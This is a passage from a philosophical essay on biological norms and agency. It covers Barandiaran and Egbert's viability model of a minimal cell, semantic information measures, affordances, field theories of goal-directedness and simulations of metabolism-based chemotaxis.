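| A | Rate of change at F = 1.0 | Rate of change at F = 1.4 | The cell survives if F stays above |
|---|---|---|---|
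| 8 | −14.4 | −1.6 | 1.095 |
| 5 | −1.875 | +3.125 | 1.095 |
| 2 | −0.6 | +0.2 | 1.30 |
| 1.5 | −0.63 | −0.18 | 1.56 |
| 1 | −0.575 | −0.375 | 2.15 |

A cell can shrink without failing. At F = 1.4, a cell with A = 8 shrinks quite fast but settles at 7.57, while a cell with A = 1.5 shrinks much more slowly but dies. The final column gives the food level that separates survival from death. At F = 1.0, any cell with A above 3.65 survives if food rises to just above 1.095 and stays there, while smaller cells need more food.

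The survival limit of 1.095 follows from how fast the cell makes and loses its catalysts, and it would change if those rates changed. The modellers chose the rates, but they did not have to choose the limit separately.

### Viable, precarious and terminal states

Barandiaran and Egbert use this equation to divide the viability space, which has A and F as its dimensions. Unlike Ashby's space, which contained only the organism's vital variables, theirs also includes the outside conditions those variables depend on, because the same amount of A can be safe with one supply of food and fatal with another.

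A cell in the viable region will stay alive if conditions remain as they are. A cell in the precarious region will die unless conditions change. This sense of "precarious" is narrower than the one in which every self-maintaining system is precarious. A cell in the terminal region is still alive but will die however conditions change. At F = 1.0, cells with A = 5 and A = 2 are both in the precarious region, so a timely increase in food can still rescue them.

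This gives a precise sense in which a living system can fail and recover. Death is still all or nothing, but a cell can also cross the boundary from the viable region into the precarious one and return.

The boundary of the terminal region has a weaker basis than the others, however. In the equation, a large enough dose of food could rescue a cell with any amount of A above zero, so a terminal region exists only if something limits how fast F can change. Barandiaran and Egbert suggest that the permeability of the cell's membrane might do so. That limit is plausible and belongs to the cell, but their equation doesn't include a membrane. The terminal boundary therefore depends on an extra assumption, unlike the boundary of the viable region, which follows from the chemistry they model.

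### The normative field

Some precarious states are worse than others, and Barandiaran and Egbert measure how much worse with what they call the normative field. For each precarious state, the field gives the slowest steady increase in F that would bring the cell into the viable region before it becomes terminal. A slow increase is enough if the cell has a lot of A, because the cell has time, but the increase must be fast if A and F are both low.

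The thresholds in the table above simplify this idea by assuming that food jumps to a new level at once and stays there. The field concerns food that increases gradually while the cell keeps shrinking. If we start the equation at F = 1.0 and step it forward in time, with no further limit on F, a cell with A = 5 recovers when food rises by 0.05 per unit of time. A cell with A = 2 does not recover when food rises by 0.2 per unit of time, but does at 0.3. Even at 0.3, this cell keeps shrinking until F is nearly 1.6, well above the 1.30 in the table, because it loses A while food is still rising.

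Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, explains why the definition includes a minimum and a steady change. It includes a minimum because a norm concerns what has to happen. People can eat more than they need, but only the amount they need is required. The change is steady because a hungry animal need not satisfy its whole need immediately. If the norm were only to eat enough before it is too late, the animal could not violate it until the last possible moment. With a required rate, one can judge at any time whether the animal is doing enough, and the rate increases the longer the animal waits.

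The field describes what would happen to the cell under various conditions and how those conditions would have to change for the cell to survive. It is not a mechanism inside the cell, so Barandiaran and Egbert call norms "virtual" and deny that norms themselves have causal effects. Meeting a norm can still have effects, as when a heart pumps enough blood to keep the body alive.

### Three cells looking for food

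So far the cell does nothing to obtain food. Barandiaran and Egbert next put it in a two-dimensional environment where food is most concentrated at the centre and thins out with distance. The cell moves roughly as *E. coli* does, swimming straight until food seems to be decreasing, then tumbling to face a random new direction. It compares the current food level with the level a moment earlier, but each comparison includes a small random error, so the cell sometimes swims the wrong way. Mistakes are most likely where the food level changes so gradually that the error is larger than the real difference.

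Their article shows three typical runs, starting at different distances from the peak. Two of the cells survive, one of them after making two mistakes. This cell starts in the precarious region and heads towards more food, turns away from the peak, then turns back and becomes viable. It later strays out of the viable region before returning for good. Its swimming saved it from death by changing its food supply, even though parts of that swimming went against its norms.

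The third cell also starts by moving slightly the wrong way. When A has fallen to about 2, the cell is moving towards more food, as the normative field requires, but not fast enough. It enters the terminal region and dies.

These runs illustrate the concepts, but three are too few to show how often such cells recover. They show that the model can describe an error by a cell that survives and a correct response by a cell that is dying. In Ashby's picture, both surviving cells would just count as alive.

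### Following a norm and still failing

Barandiaran and Egbert define norm-following behaviour as a change that a system makes to its interaction with the environment, where the effect of the change correlates positively with the normative field. If the correlation is negative, the behaviour goes against the norm. The definition concerns the direction of the effect; whether the behaviour achieves enough is a separate question. The dying cell's last attempt to reach food follows the norm, but its effect is too small.

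To examine this more exactly, Barandiaran and Egbert replace the error-prone swimmer with one that always heads straight for the peak. At distance x from the peak, the food level is F = 2e^(−x²), and the cell covers a tenth of its remaining distance per unit of time. Its food supply therefore increases at the rate

dF/dt = 0.2 × F × ln(2/F)

At F = 1.0, this comes to about 0.14 per unit of time, and the rate never exceeds 0.15. By the earlier calculation, a cell with A = 5 needs at most 0.05, so it survives. A cell with A = 2 needs more than 0.2, so it dies even though it makes no mistakes. It would live if it could swim three times as fast.

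The cell with A = 5 is in what Barandiaran and Egbert call the adaptive region, the part of the precarious region from which the system's behaviour can return it to viability. The cell with A = 2 is in the futile region, where it will die whatever it does. Both regions depend on the environment as well as on the cell's abilities. Even at the peak, where F is 2.0, a cell needs A of at least about 1.09 to recover. Below that, moving faster can't save the cell in this environment, although richer food elsewhere might.

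In a futile state, some increase in food would still save the cell, but its abilities or surroundings prevent that increase. The cell therefore still has a norm, which it can follow but not satisfy. In a terminal state, no change of conditions would help, so there is no norm left. A norm can persist even when the cell can't satisfy it, just as a starving animal on a barren island still needs food. The principle that nothing ought to do what it can't do applies to blame, which is not at issue here.

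The definition leaves open how long to measure the correlation. The cell that strayed and recovered followed its norm overall but went against it for short stretches. A patient's tremor that happens to warm her on a cold night raises the same question. That night, the shaking correlates with what her body needs, but over a year it would continue through warm nights too, and most of the correlation would disappear. A longer period excludes such luck, but nothing in the model determines how long it should be. Even a reliable correlation does not require the system to detect how it is doing. Barandiaran and Egbert admit that their cell follows its norms blindly, since it responds to food and not to its own level of A.

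### Three ways for a part to go wrong

Barandiaran later extended the normative field from whole organisms to their parts, arguing against an account by Saborido, Moreno and Mossio. They also derive norms from self-maintenance, but they hold that a part either has a function or lacks one, and that only malfunction comes in degrees. On their account, a part malfunctions when it meets the needs of the body's present way of maintaining itself but fails to respond when a regulatory mechanism acts to switch the body to another. For instance, a coronary artery may carry enough blood while a person rests, but it malfunctions if it can't widen enough for the increased flow when danger makes the heart pump faster.

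Barandiaran objects that this excludes ordinary cases of malfunction. If the artery becomes so stiff that it restricts the flow even at rest, no switch has taken place, so under the definition it isn't malfunctioning. The nervous system can't malfunction by failing to send the danger signal either, unless some still higher mechanism was supposed to regulate it. The stiff artery still carries some of the blood that the heart needs, which counts against the possible reply that it has lost its function altogether. The objection seems decisive against the definition as it stands. Barandiaran adds that most regulation consists of continuous adjustment. Hormone and enzyme levels, for example, rise and fall without switching the body from one state to another.

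On Barandiaran's alternative, one fixes the part in question, looks at how the rest of the system would develop, and works out what the part would have to contribute. This yields three kinds of dysfunction, which one can illustrate with a mechanism that should warm a body when it is too cold:

- A subfunctional mechanism warms the body, but too slowly.
- A malfunctional mechanism cools the body further, or heats and cools it at random.
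- A nonfunctional mechanism does nothing, or nothing that affects the body's temperature.

A part's inactivity is a dysfunction only if its activity is needed. For example, the warming mechanism is not malfunctioning when it stays off in a warm body.

These distinctions are useful because the three failures call for different remedies. A doctor might strengthen a mechanism that is too weak but would want to stop one that works in the wrong direction. However, Barandiaran also says that a part functions properly whenever its effects correlate positively with the normative field. By that wording, the slow warming mechanism is both functioning properly and dysfunctional. The simplest repair is to say that a part follows the norm if its effects go in the right direction, but functions properly only if they are also large enough. That would also fit the dying cell, whose last movements followed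 its norm without meeting it.

### Which part is at fault

The normative field can show that a cell is getting too little food without showing why. Its membrane may be taking in food too slowly, or the cell may be swimming too slowly towards richer food. Barandiaran proposes varying each part in a simulation to see whether changing that part alone would meet the need. The changes must stay within what the part could physically do and what the rest of the cell could tolerate. A membrane that took in food very fast would not help if the cell could not expel the resulting waste.

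If the membrane is already working at its limit, the next step is to examine the swimming. If the membrane could do more but an inhibitor is blocking its channels, the next step is to look for an earlier cause, perhaps a missing enzyme that would normally neutralise the inhibitor. The dysfunction then occurs in the membrane, but the missing enzyme is responsible for it.

These limits on what a part could do also prevent parts from being wrongly judged subfunctional in the futile region. The perfect gradient-climber with A = 2 swims too slowly to survive, but if it is already swimming as fast as its body allows, none of its parts need be defective, and the cell has met conditions that it can't survive. This judgement depends on how one sets the feasible range. A range based on what other cells of the same kind can do would bring back the comparison with a population that the organisational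 account was meant to avoid, so the range has to come from the mechanics of the individual cell.

Compensation raises another difficulty. If one kidney is damaged, the other enlarges and filters more blood, so the body's overall filtration may stay normal. The normative field then seems to show no failure, although one kidney is plainly not working properly. Barandiaran answers that compensation causes harm over time. Prolonged overwork scars the healthy kidney's filtering units, which reduces its capacity and eventually threatens the body. Similarly, muscles can stabilise a knee with a torn ligament but may wear down its cartilage by changing how the joint moves. This answer works for these cases, but it would be weaker for a part whose loss the body could make up with almost no harm. One might reasonably doubt whether such a loss is a dysfunction for that organism.

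### What a healthy system has to do

Barandiaran and Egbert class behaviour in the viable region, where the normative field is zero, as neutral. Barandiaran writes that even if food begins to run short, the processes that supply it need not be dysfunctional until the cell enters the precarious region. This is awkward because organisms often act before they are in danger. A squirrel that buries nuts while it is well fed would not be following a norm. Under the normativity condition, only regulation counts as action, so a well-fed bacterium swimming towards sugar might not be acting.

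Barandiaran finds the norm for swimming by asking what would happen if the bacterium did not swim, and this suggests a reply. A real bacterium that stayed in place would use up the food around it and begin to starve, so swimming contributes to its safety even while it is well fed. The 2014 model can't show this because its cell does not deplete the food.

Barandiaran doubts that a safe region exists for most processes in isolation, and adds an upper limit on A to the model to show how one could fail to exist. Suppose the cell bursts when A reaches 3. In the 2014 equation, every stable living state has A of at least 3.65, so this cell can never reach one. With constant food it will either starve or burst, unless it sits exactly on a tipping point. It can stay alive only by alternating between eating more and eating less. Barandiaran therefore defines the field by the change needed to avoid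 irreversible disintegration rather than to reach a safe region.

Barrett makes the related objection that norms of this type are purely negative. They push a system away from danger but don't make any safe state better than another. Asking what would happen if the bacterium did not swim helps to assess actions that prevent danger, but it doesn't rank two equally secure ways of living. García and Barandiaran suggested in 2025 that a model could instead maximise variables related to viability. A cell in no immediate danger could then still do better or worse depending, for example, on the reserves it built up.

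This would make norms positive as well as negative, but it leaves open which variable the system should maximise. Maximising A itself would be a mistake, as the cell that bursts shows. Maximising the chance of survival avoids that problem, though the norm would still concern only survival. Such a norm is also harder to defend as a requirement, because the argument from self-maintenance shows only that a system must meet certain conditions to exist, and a system can exist without being as secure as possible.

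### How far the model reaches

The 2014 model has only one internal variable and one outside condition, and more food is always good for its cell. This makes the field easy to find, since one only has to calculate how fast F must increase. Real organisms have many needs, and satisfying one may interfere with another. They may also have several separate viable regions, with different ways of reaching each. A person short of food might survive by eating a little more or by combining a smaller meal with less activity. Barandiaran handles such combinations by calculating the minimum for each part while holding the others fixed, but this does not determine which combination the organism ought to choose.

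The model cell's organisation is also fixed, whereas organisms can change their own limits. An animal exposed to slowly increasing doses of a poison may come to tolerate an amount that would have killed it at the start. Ruiz-Mirazo and Mavelli have simulated a simple cell that changes the concentration at which it bursts by producing small proteins that alter its membrane's elasticity. For systems like these, the normative field would have to change along with the system, because a state that was once precarious might become viable.

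The modeller must also choose a level of description. Barandiaran and Egbert point out that a state that looks viable in a model of the whole metabolism may be precarious in a more detailed one. A body at rest, for instance, looks stable only if we assume its heart keeps beating. This doesn't make the dependence any less real, but it means an organism's "viable region" is shorthand for its viable region given that certain parts are working.

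The model does not represent a complete agent, and Barandiaran and Egbert don't claim that it does. They acknowledge that one self-producing reaction may not be enough to make an individual, and that a cell whose movements depend entirely on the food around it may not meet the asymmetry condition. They also only partly define a vital variable. In their model, the cell dies when A reaches zero, but as Barandiaran notes, a real cell would probably die much earlier.

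Barandiaran and Egbert have no general method for finding the normative field when several outside conditions matter at once. Barandiaran concedes that modelling the whole viability space of any living organism may not be feasible, because the difficulty grows exponentially, but argues that philosophy needs to say what norms are even if they are hard to measure. That is a fair defence of the definition. In practice, a doctor reading a blood test relies on a few indicators, with thresholds that often come from population averages, and must judge what they mean for that patient.

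## How a system's norms determine which interactions matter to it

Heat, light, gravity, dissolved salts and collisions with water molecules all affect a bacterium in a pond. The physical size of an effect does not show how much it matters to the bacterium. Water molecules knock the bacterium about constantly without harming it, while a trace of antibiotic can kill it.

According to Barandiaran and colleagues, the bacterium's own organisation sorts these influences into what it needs, what can harm it and what makes no difference. Because a cell keeps itself going in one particular way, its metabolism needs some chemicals from outside and breaks down in the presence of others. The sorting differs between organisms. People die within minutes without oxygen, but the bacterium that causes tetanus cannot grow where there is much of it.

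Barandiaran and colleagues count a chemical as relevant if it can affect the system or if the system needs it. The first condition is too broad, because almost everything nearby affects a cell in some way. Their claim works better if "affect" means "affect whether the system can keep going".

### Sugar and sense-making

Francisco Varela gave the example of a bacterium swimming towards a higher concentration of sucrose, which the philosopher Evan Thompson later used too. Sucrose has the same molecular structure whether or not anything eats it. But it is food only for an organism whose metabolism can use it, so being food is a relation between the molecule and a metabolism. Varela and Thompson can accept that the chemistry of sucrose doesn't depend on the bacterium, since that chemistry is part of what makes sucrose usable.

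Enactive theorists call the bacterium's side of this relation "sense-making", because an organism deals with its surroundings according to what they mean for its survival. Sense-making at this level need not involve thought. The bacterium makes sense of sugar by swimming towards it and digesting it. Barrett traces enactive theory's concern with norms to a 2002 paper by Andreas Weber and Varela, who drew on Jonas to interpret autopoiesis as purposive.

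"Sense-making" covers two facts that can come apart. Sugar is good for the bacterium, and the bacterium treats sugar differently from other things.

### The equations and the diver

Barandiaran and colleagues use three equations to describe how a system can change an interaction:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the system and E the state of its environment. Q is the set of conditions under which they interact, including some inside the system. The first two equations are symmetrical, since how S and E each change depends on both. The third breaks the symmetry because, during a limited period T, the state of the system changes p, which stands for some of the conditions in Q.

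For the diver on the cliff, S includes the tension in her muscles, E includes the rock and the sea, and p includes the fact that the rock is holding her up. When she jumps, her muscles change S, which changes p from supported to unsupported. If she had made the same movements a hundred metres inland, she would have landed on the grass. The effect of a change in S therefore depends on the rest of Q, much of which she can't alter, such as gravity and the depth of the water.

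The environment, E, doesn't appear in the third equation, but the diver's jump can still have outside causes. By the first equation, E has been shaping S all along, and perhaps the sight of the water prompted her to jump. The third equation requires only that the change in p come about through her state. One could also object that treating p as another variable would restore the symmetry. Barandiaran and colleagues answer that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, are mathematically difficult to treat this way. Still, a simulation could include the contact between her feet and the rock in its description of the state, so the line between variables and conditions may depend partly on how one builds the model.

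The equations also don't include any reason for p to change in one way rather than another. A boulder on the same cliff might crack internally and fall, which would fit the third equation once. The 2009 account doesn't count the boulder as an agent because it requires modulation to be systematic and repeated, but a tremor can meet that requirement.

Now suppose that a wildfire reaches the clifftop. The diver can stay where she is, jump into deep water or jump onto rocks. All three obey the same physical laws, but jumping into deep water is best given what her body needs to survive. A norm ranks the available changes in p. If she jumps into the water because it is the safe option, the norm also helps to explain why p changed as it did. The viability space does the same for a simple cell by showing which changes in its food supply would save it.

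### Measuring which information matters

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, offer a way to quantify part of this idea. They start from Shannon's theory of information, which measures how much knowing the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Such information is "syntactic" because it measures correlation, whether or not the correlation is useful. They define semantic information as the syntactic information about the environment that is "causally necessary for the system to maintain its own existence".

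Kolchinsky and Wolpert want a measure that depends on how a system works now, and they avoid two more familiar approaches. The first is to supply the goal from outside, as an economist might by calling information valuable if it helps a trader make money. The second is to appeal to past selection, as a biologist might by saying that a small black spot means "fly" to a frog because snapping at such spots helped its ancestors.

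Their procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the world into a system X and an environment Y, choose a period of time, and specify how likely each combination of starting states is.
2. Choose a viability function V, which measures how far the system still exists at the end of the period. They use negative entropy, V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which is high when the system is confined to a few of its possible states.
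3. Scramble the correlation between system and environment by replacing the joint probability p(x, y) with p(x)p(y). Let both run, and see how much lower V is at the end. The drop is the value of the information.
4. Scramble only part of the correlation, by lumping together some states of the environment so that the system can't tell them apart. Of all the ways to do this without changing V, find the one that leaves the least information. What remains is the amount of semantic information.

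Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine moving three kinds of system to new places. Rocks swapped between fields are no more likely to crumble within a year. Hurricanes moved to other places with warm sea and cool air are about as strong an hour later. But birds that have hidden food can't find it after being moved to random forests, and more of them die within the year. Of the three, only the birds had much useful information about where they were.

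The fourth step separates useful information from the rest. Suppose an animal has one bit of information about which of two places contains food, and 1,000 bits about its surroundings that never affect its survival. Scrambling all 1,001 bits would harm the animal, but scrambling only the irrelevant 1,000 would not.

A slightly larger example shows how the calculation works. Food lies in one of five places in a row, each equally likely. An agent starts in the middle, at place 3, and knows exactly where the food is, so it has log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of information. It walks towards the food and eats once it is within one place of it. If the food is at 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat at once, so it doesn't matter which of these it is. The agent only has to distinguish three cases, with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5:

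0.2 × log₂ 5 + 0.6 × log₂(5/3) + 0.2 × log₂ 5 ≈ 1.37 bits

The other 0.95 bits don't affect its survival. Scrambling everything lowers V by about 22.1 bits, because the agent then often starves and enters a disordered "death" state.

A differently built agent could do the same task with less than the 1.37 bits this one needs. If it walked left unless the food was at place 5, it would always eat but would need to distinguish only two cases, which takes about 0.72 bits. What a system needs to know therefore depends on how it is organised, even when the environment and the need for food are the same.

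Information can also do harm. If a mutant bacterium detected food and swam away from it, scrambling its information would help it survive. The value of its information is negative, but the amount of semantic information is not, because the fourth step counts every bit that raises or lowers viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert regard this as an advantage, since a theory of meaning should allow a system to be mistaken.

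### Who chooses the standard of viability

Kolchinsky and Wolpert concede that the scientist, not the system, chooses the viability function. This looks like the fault they found with the economist's approach. They answer that a viability function has to apply to any physical system, whereas the trader's goal applies only to the trader. They add that continued existence is a precondition for almost any other goal, and they hope that scientists could eventually derive the function from the dynamics of the system and its surroundings.

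Their choice of low entropy as the measure is convenient for physics but doubtful as a norm. A bacterium frozen solid may have very low entropy without living in any ordinary sense. They note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could keep its entropy low while losing its identity. An alternative measure is the probability that the system stays within the states in which it can maintain itself. This is closer to what the normativity condition needs, but nobody can list those states for a real *E. coli*.

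The measure therefore presupposes an account of norms and can't replace one. Once a system's organisation has determined what counts as lasting, the measure can show which information helps the system last.

### Foragers, bacteria and synthetic cells

The first detailed application was to an animal-like forager. In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent that burns fuel as it moves at constant speed. It detects food within a distance R and collects any food within a smaller distance r. They then added errors to the direction its sensor gave. For each of 200 levels of error, they ran the simulation 10,000 times and recorded how long the agent lived.

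Small errors made almost no difference. Beyond a certain point, which they call the semantic threshold, the agent's expected lifetime fell sharply. The reason is geometrical. An agent that sets off at a slight angle will still pass close enough to the food to collect it, but one that is further off may miss. For food at the edge of its range, the largest harmless angle is arcsin(r/R), and the sensor must therefore supply

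log₂ π − log₂ arcsin(r/R) bits

each time it detects food. If the agent can detect food twice as far away as it can collect it, it can be 30 degrees off and needs log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. If it detects food ten times as far away, it can be only about 6 degrees off and needs roughly 5 bits. The agent's speed and rate of fuel use don't appear in the formula, and the threshold stayed in the same place when Sowinski and colleagues tried three other search strategies.

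Real bacteria have no sensor for the direction of food, so Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, applied the measure to a simulated bacterium that swims and tumbles much as *E. coli* does. It starts with a weight of 1, loses 0.05 at every step and gains 0.2 when it finds a nutrient, so without food it dies after 20 steps. The food source also moves. They found that the amount of information the bacterium could use to improve its chances of survival depended strongly on its environment.

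Researchers have also applied the measure to synthetic cells, cell-like compartments that chemists assemble from molecules and that are not yet alive. Ruzzante, Del Moro and Magarini (2023), in *Synthetic Cells Extract Semantic Information From Their Environment*, simulated one that would release a toxin when it detected a chemical from cancer cells. Stano (2023), in *Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life*, reports that this cell had 2.32 bits of information about its environment, of which 1.92 mattered. These figures would result if the environment had five equally likely states and the cell could confuse two of them without harm.

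But "viability" here means success in producing the toxin. Failure would disappoint the people who wanted the toxin but leave the cell no worse off. Del Moro and Magarini (2024), in *Semantic Information as a Measure of Synthetic Cells' Knowledge of the Environment*, extended the work to information that the cell acquires over time, and they also treat its functionality as a proxy for its existence. The same mathematics thus works for both derived and intrinsic norms. Stano is clear about this and describes the cell as machine-like. He suggests that measuring whether a more organism-like cell continues to exist would be closer to the original idea.

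All these results come from simulations, though *The Physics of Life* (2025) proposes an experiment on semantic information in a flow reactor.

### Mattering without being noticed

What matters to a system can differ from what it responds to. People can't sense ionising radiation, but a large dose kills them. By the standard of what a human body needs to survive, radiation matters a great deal, and it mattered before anyone had discovered it.

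Conversely, a system can respond to an interaction that doesn't matter to it. Some people sneeze when they step into bright sunlight, though the light isn't harming them and sneezing doesn't help them.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure doesn't capture everything that matters to a system, because it measures only the value of information. Suppose one room in ten contains a deadly source of radiation and people enter rooms without knowing which one. Shuffling them between rooms leaves the same proportion dead, so they have no semantic information about the radiation. If each person carried a working detector and left when it sounded, nobody would die. Scrambling the detectors' readings would then kill people, so the readings would contain about 0.47 bits of semantic information, even though the radiation is no more dangerous than before.

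The same is true of things a system needs. Sowinski and colleagues calculated how long their forager would live if its sensor gave it completely random directions. It would still run into some food by chance. At a high enough speed, these chance encounters alone would keep it going indefinitely. At half that speed, it would live twice as long as its initial fuel would last. The forager depends on this extra food even though it has no information about where the food is. Similarly, people always need oxygen but seldom need to know where to find it.

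An organism's world therefore includes things it can't detect, contrary to a simple reading of sense-making. Its organisation determines what is good or bad for it, while its senses and mechanisms determine what it can do something about. Agency requires some overlap between the two. A bacterium can regulate its interactions with sugar because it both needs sugar and responds to it, whereas a person without a detector can't regulate her exposure to radiation, even though she ought to avoid it.

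Sometimes the environment responds to the system instead. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention an artificial pancreas, which monitors a patient's blood sugar and delivers insulin. The patient survives because the device has information about her. Similarly, the kitten may stay warm because its mother moves closer when it gets cold. Measuring the information in each direction separately would help to distinguish this kitten from one that crawls towards its mother. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information, but for this purpose both the information and the norm that makes it useful have to be the system's own.

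### Affordances

Ecological psychologists would object to locating so much of what makes an interaction matter inside the organism. James Gibson, who founded the approach, used the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, whether good or bad. The surface of a pond can support a water strider but not a cow. This affordance depends on both the pond and the animal, so one can't find it by studying either alone.

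William Warren showed in the 1980s that affordances can be precise. Short and tall people disagreed about which steps they could climb without using their hands, but both groups put the limit at about 0.88 of their own leg length. Whether someone can climb a step depends on both the height of the step and the length of her legs.

This is a good reason not to describe meaning as something that an organism projects onto neutral surroundings. The sugar example is compatible with this point, because being food was already a relation between the sugar and the organism. Affordances also leave a role for norms. Gibson held that an object affords what it does whether or not the animal currently needs it, so an apple is still edible when nobody is hungry. The cliff affords jumping to the diver both on a quiet afternoon and during a wildfire. To explain why she should jump during the wildfire but not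 on the quiet afternoon, we need to know what would happen to her if she stayed.

### Steering by external fields

In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea argue that a system's direction comes from outside it, and that breaking the system down into mechanisms can't fully explain how it pursues a goal. On their theory, goal-directed behaviour is persistent, in that the system returns to its course after a disturbance, and plastic, in that it can find the course from many starting points. A field that surrounds the system makes both possible. For a bacterium moving towards food, the field is the chemical gradient. *Field goals* adds the examples of a sunflower that follows the sun and an autonomous car that steers by satellite signals.

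Field theorists accept that the inside of a system contributes. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) accepts that a dung beetle couldn't move away from a dung pile without its visual system, motor controls and neural pathways. Field theorists claim that these mechanisms would have nothing to steer by without a field. This seems right for the bacterium. In a perfectly uniform solution, it could swim and tumble as well as ever but would have no way to head for food.

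The sunflower is a less convincing example. According to *Field goals*, its head would stop moving without the sun's rays because it would have no direction. Yet young sunflowers turn back towards the east at night, when there are no rays to follow, because an internal clock helps control their growth. A field theorist could say that earlier sunlight set the clock, but then the plant's guidance is internal for at least part of the day.

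The more serious difficulty for the normativity condition is that a field can direct a system without making any outcome a failure. The normal bacterium and the mutant that swims away from food can both behave persistently and plastically in the same gradient, one going up it and the other down. Only the mutant is starving itself, and one can't tell this from the gradient. Aeon's *A new field theory reveals the hidden forces that guide us*, a popular account of the theory, extends it to falling rocks, which can't fail at falling, just as a planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature.

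Babcock and McShea could appeal to a larger field, such as an ecological setting where natural selection removes the mutants. That would explain why such bacteria are rare, but the mutant is already starving, whatever happens to its lineage. They might also reply that they set out to explain goal-directedness, not norms. *Living systems are targeted* (2025), which challenges the theory, describes externalist views in general as explaining the ends of living things by nonnormative phenomena. On this reading, field theory can be right about what steers a bacterium without explaining why going the other way would be bad for it.

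### What the environment contributes

Interactional asymmetry requires an agent to be the active source of an interaction, and people often add "rather than the environment". This can't mean that the agent causes the interaction alone, or that all the guidance comes from within, because the diver needs a cliff and the bacterium needs a gradient.

Barandiaran and colleagues could naturally reply that the environment supplies the options and the organisation supplies their value. A comparison between organisms in the same air supports this reply, since oxygen is necessary for a person but harmful to a tetanus bacterium.

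But changing the environment can also change the value of an option. Turning towards a patch of food may save a forager in a barren area and make no difference where food is everywhere. Jumping saves the diver if the water is deep and kills her if it is shallow. The organisation supplies the standard, and the value of an option depends on what would happen to a system with that standard in those surroundings. The reply is therefore too simple if it means that the organisation alone gives each option its value. Stano likewise calls meaning relational, since the same environment can provide different amounts of useful information to differently organised cells.

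This version incorporates much from Gibson and field theory, but it keeps the asymmetry that the normativity condition needs. When the diver jumps, she and the sea both affect what happens, and the impact changes them both. But the outcome can be a failure only for her, because her body has to keep working to stay in existence and the sea has no such requirement.

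## How norms come to guide behaviour in cells and simpler systems

A bacterium that swims towards sugar does what its organisation requires, but that requirement may play no part in why it swims. Suppose a biologist replaced its metabolism with one that sugar poisons, without changing its sensors or flagella. Swimming towards sugar would then violate its norms. But if only the sugar outside controls its swimming, the bacterium would still swim towards it and die.

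Like Barandiaran and Egbert's model cell, such a bacterium follows its norms blindly even while sugar is good for it. Biologists usually attribute the match between behaviour and norms in real bacteria to natural selection, since ancestors whose sensors led them to useful chemicals left more descendants. This explains why the behaviour suits the bacterium, but on this account the bacterium's present norms play no part in producing it. Barandiaran and Egbert doubt whether such a system is really an agent. The case resembles the tremor that happens to warm a patient on a cold night, except that here the behaviour matches the norms reliably.

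If norms are virtual, as Barandiaran and Egbert hold, it isn't obvious how a norm could guide a cell's behaviour, since it can't turn a flagellum. Similarly, a bridge's maximum load can't set off an alarm, because it isn't one of the forces acting on the bridge. But the beams bend more as the load approaches the maximum, and an alarm can respond to that bending.

They likewise propose that the processes that establish a cell's norm can steer the cell, though the norm itself can't. In their model, these processes are the reactions that make and destroy the cell's catalysts, whose concentration is A. If the cell's swimming depended on A, or on A together with the food level, the condition of its metabolism would help cause its behaviour. They add that this works only if the survival limit arises from the metabolism. If a modeller simply decides that a cell dies at a certain point, nothing inside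 the cell need change as it reaches that point. When their cell drops below its tipping point, it switches from growing to shrinking, and other processes in the cell could respond to that change.

### A simulated cell that stops where it thrives

A model of such a cell already existed. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, simulated cells whose metabolism controls their movement. Chemotaxis is movement towards or away from chemicals, and they distinguish three ways in which metabolism could be involved:

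- In metabolism-independent chemotaxis, the metabolism builds the sensors and flagella but then has no influence on how they work from moment to moment.
- In metabolism-dependent chemotaxis, the metabolism influences the signalling pathway that connects the sensors to the flagella.
- In metabolism-based chemotaxis, the metabolism controls the flagella directly, without special sensors or a signalling pathway.

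Their model is metabolism-based, and it works as follows:

1. The cell takes in two kinds of food from its surroundings, one that supplies energy and one that supplies material.
2. A catalyst inside the cell uses both to make more of itself, leaving low-energy waste.
3. The catalyst also breaks down, so the cell runs out of it unless more food arrives.
4. The cell alternates between swimming straight and tumbling on the spot, and its chance of tumbling is proportional to the amount of catalyst.

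A hungry cell contains little catalyst, so it tumbles rarely and wanders widely. If it reaches a place where it can make plenty of catalyst, it tumbles so often that it hardly moves. It never detects which direction the food is in. Egbert and colleagues call this strategy selective stopping. It is cruder than the gradient-climbing of *E. coli*, but when Goldstein and Soyer evolved chemotactic pathways in a computer, selective stopping evolved more easily.

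Egbert and colleagues placed 100 of these cells in a grid on a square surface and varied the chemicals around them.

| What the square contained | What the cells did |
|---|---|
| A patch of food | They gathered at the patch |
| The same patch, with a different food spread evenly everywhere | They no longer gathered at the patch |
| Two foods in different corners, and later a substance that made one of them unusable | They left the corner with the unusable food but still gathered in the other |
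| Food everywhere, and later a poison concentrated in one place | They moved away from the poison |
| A food that was useless without an ingredient found only on the opposite side | Only cells that had picked up the ingredient gathered at the food |
| Energy increasing in one direction and material in another, with a patch of poison | They gathered where the combination let their metabolism run well enough |

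No part of the cell detects the second food or the poison as such. The poison reduces the amount of catalyst, and a cell with less catalyst tumbles less, so it wanders off. The cell would respond the same way to any other chemical that slowed its metabolism, including one none of its ancestors had encountered. Likewise, it will stop at a new food as soon as its metabolism can use that food.

A cell that relies on dedicated sensors has neither ability. It would swim past a food or stay in a poison that its sensors didn't detect. If something in the water made its usual food unusable, it would keep returning to that food. The metabolism-based cell would also pass the test at the start of this section, because if its metabolism changed so that sugar became poisonous, it would no longer stay near sugar.

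The history experiment in the fifth row is especially relevant to norms. Two cells can arrive at the same food and behave differently because only one of them can use it. The cell is therefore attracted to whatever its metabolism needs at that moment, not to a fixed list of chemicals.

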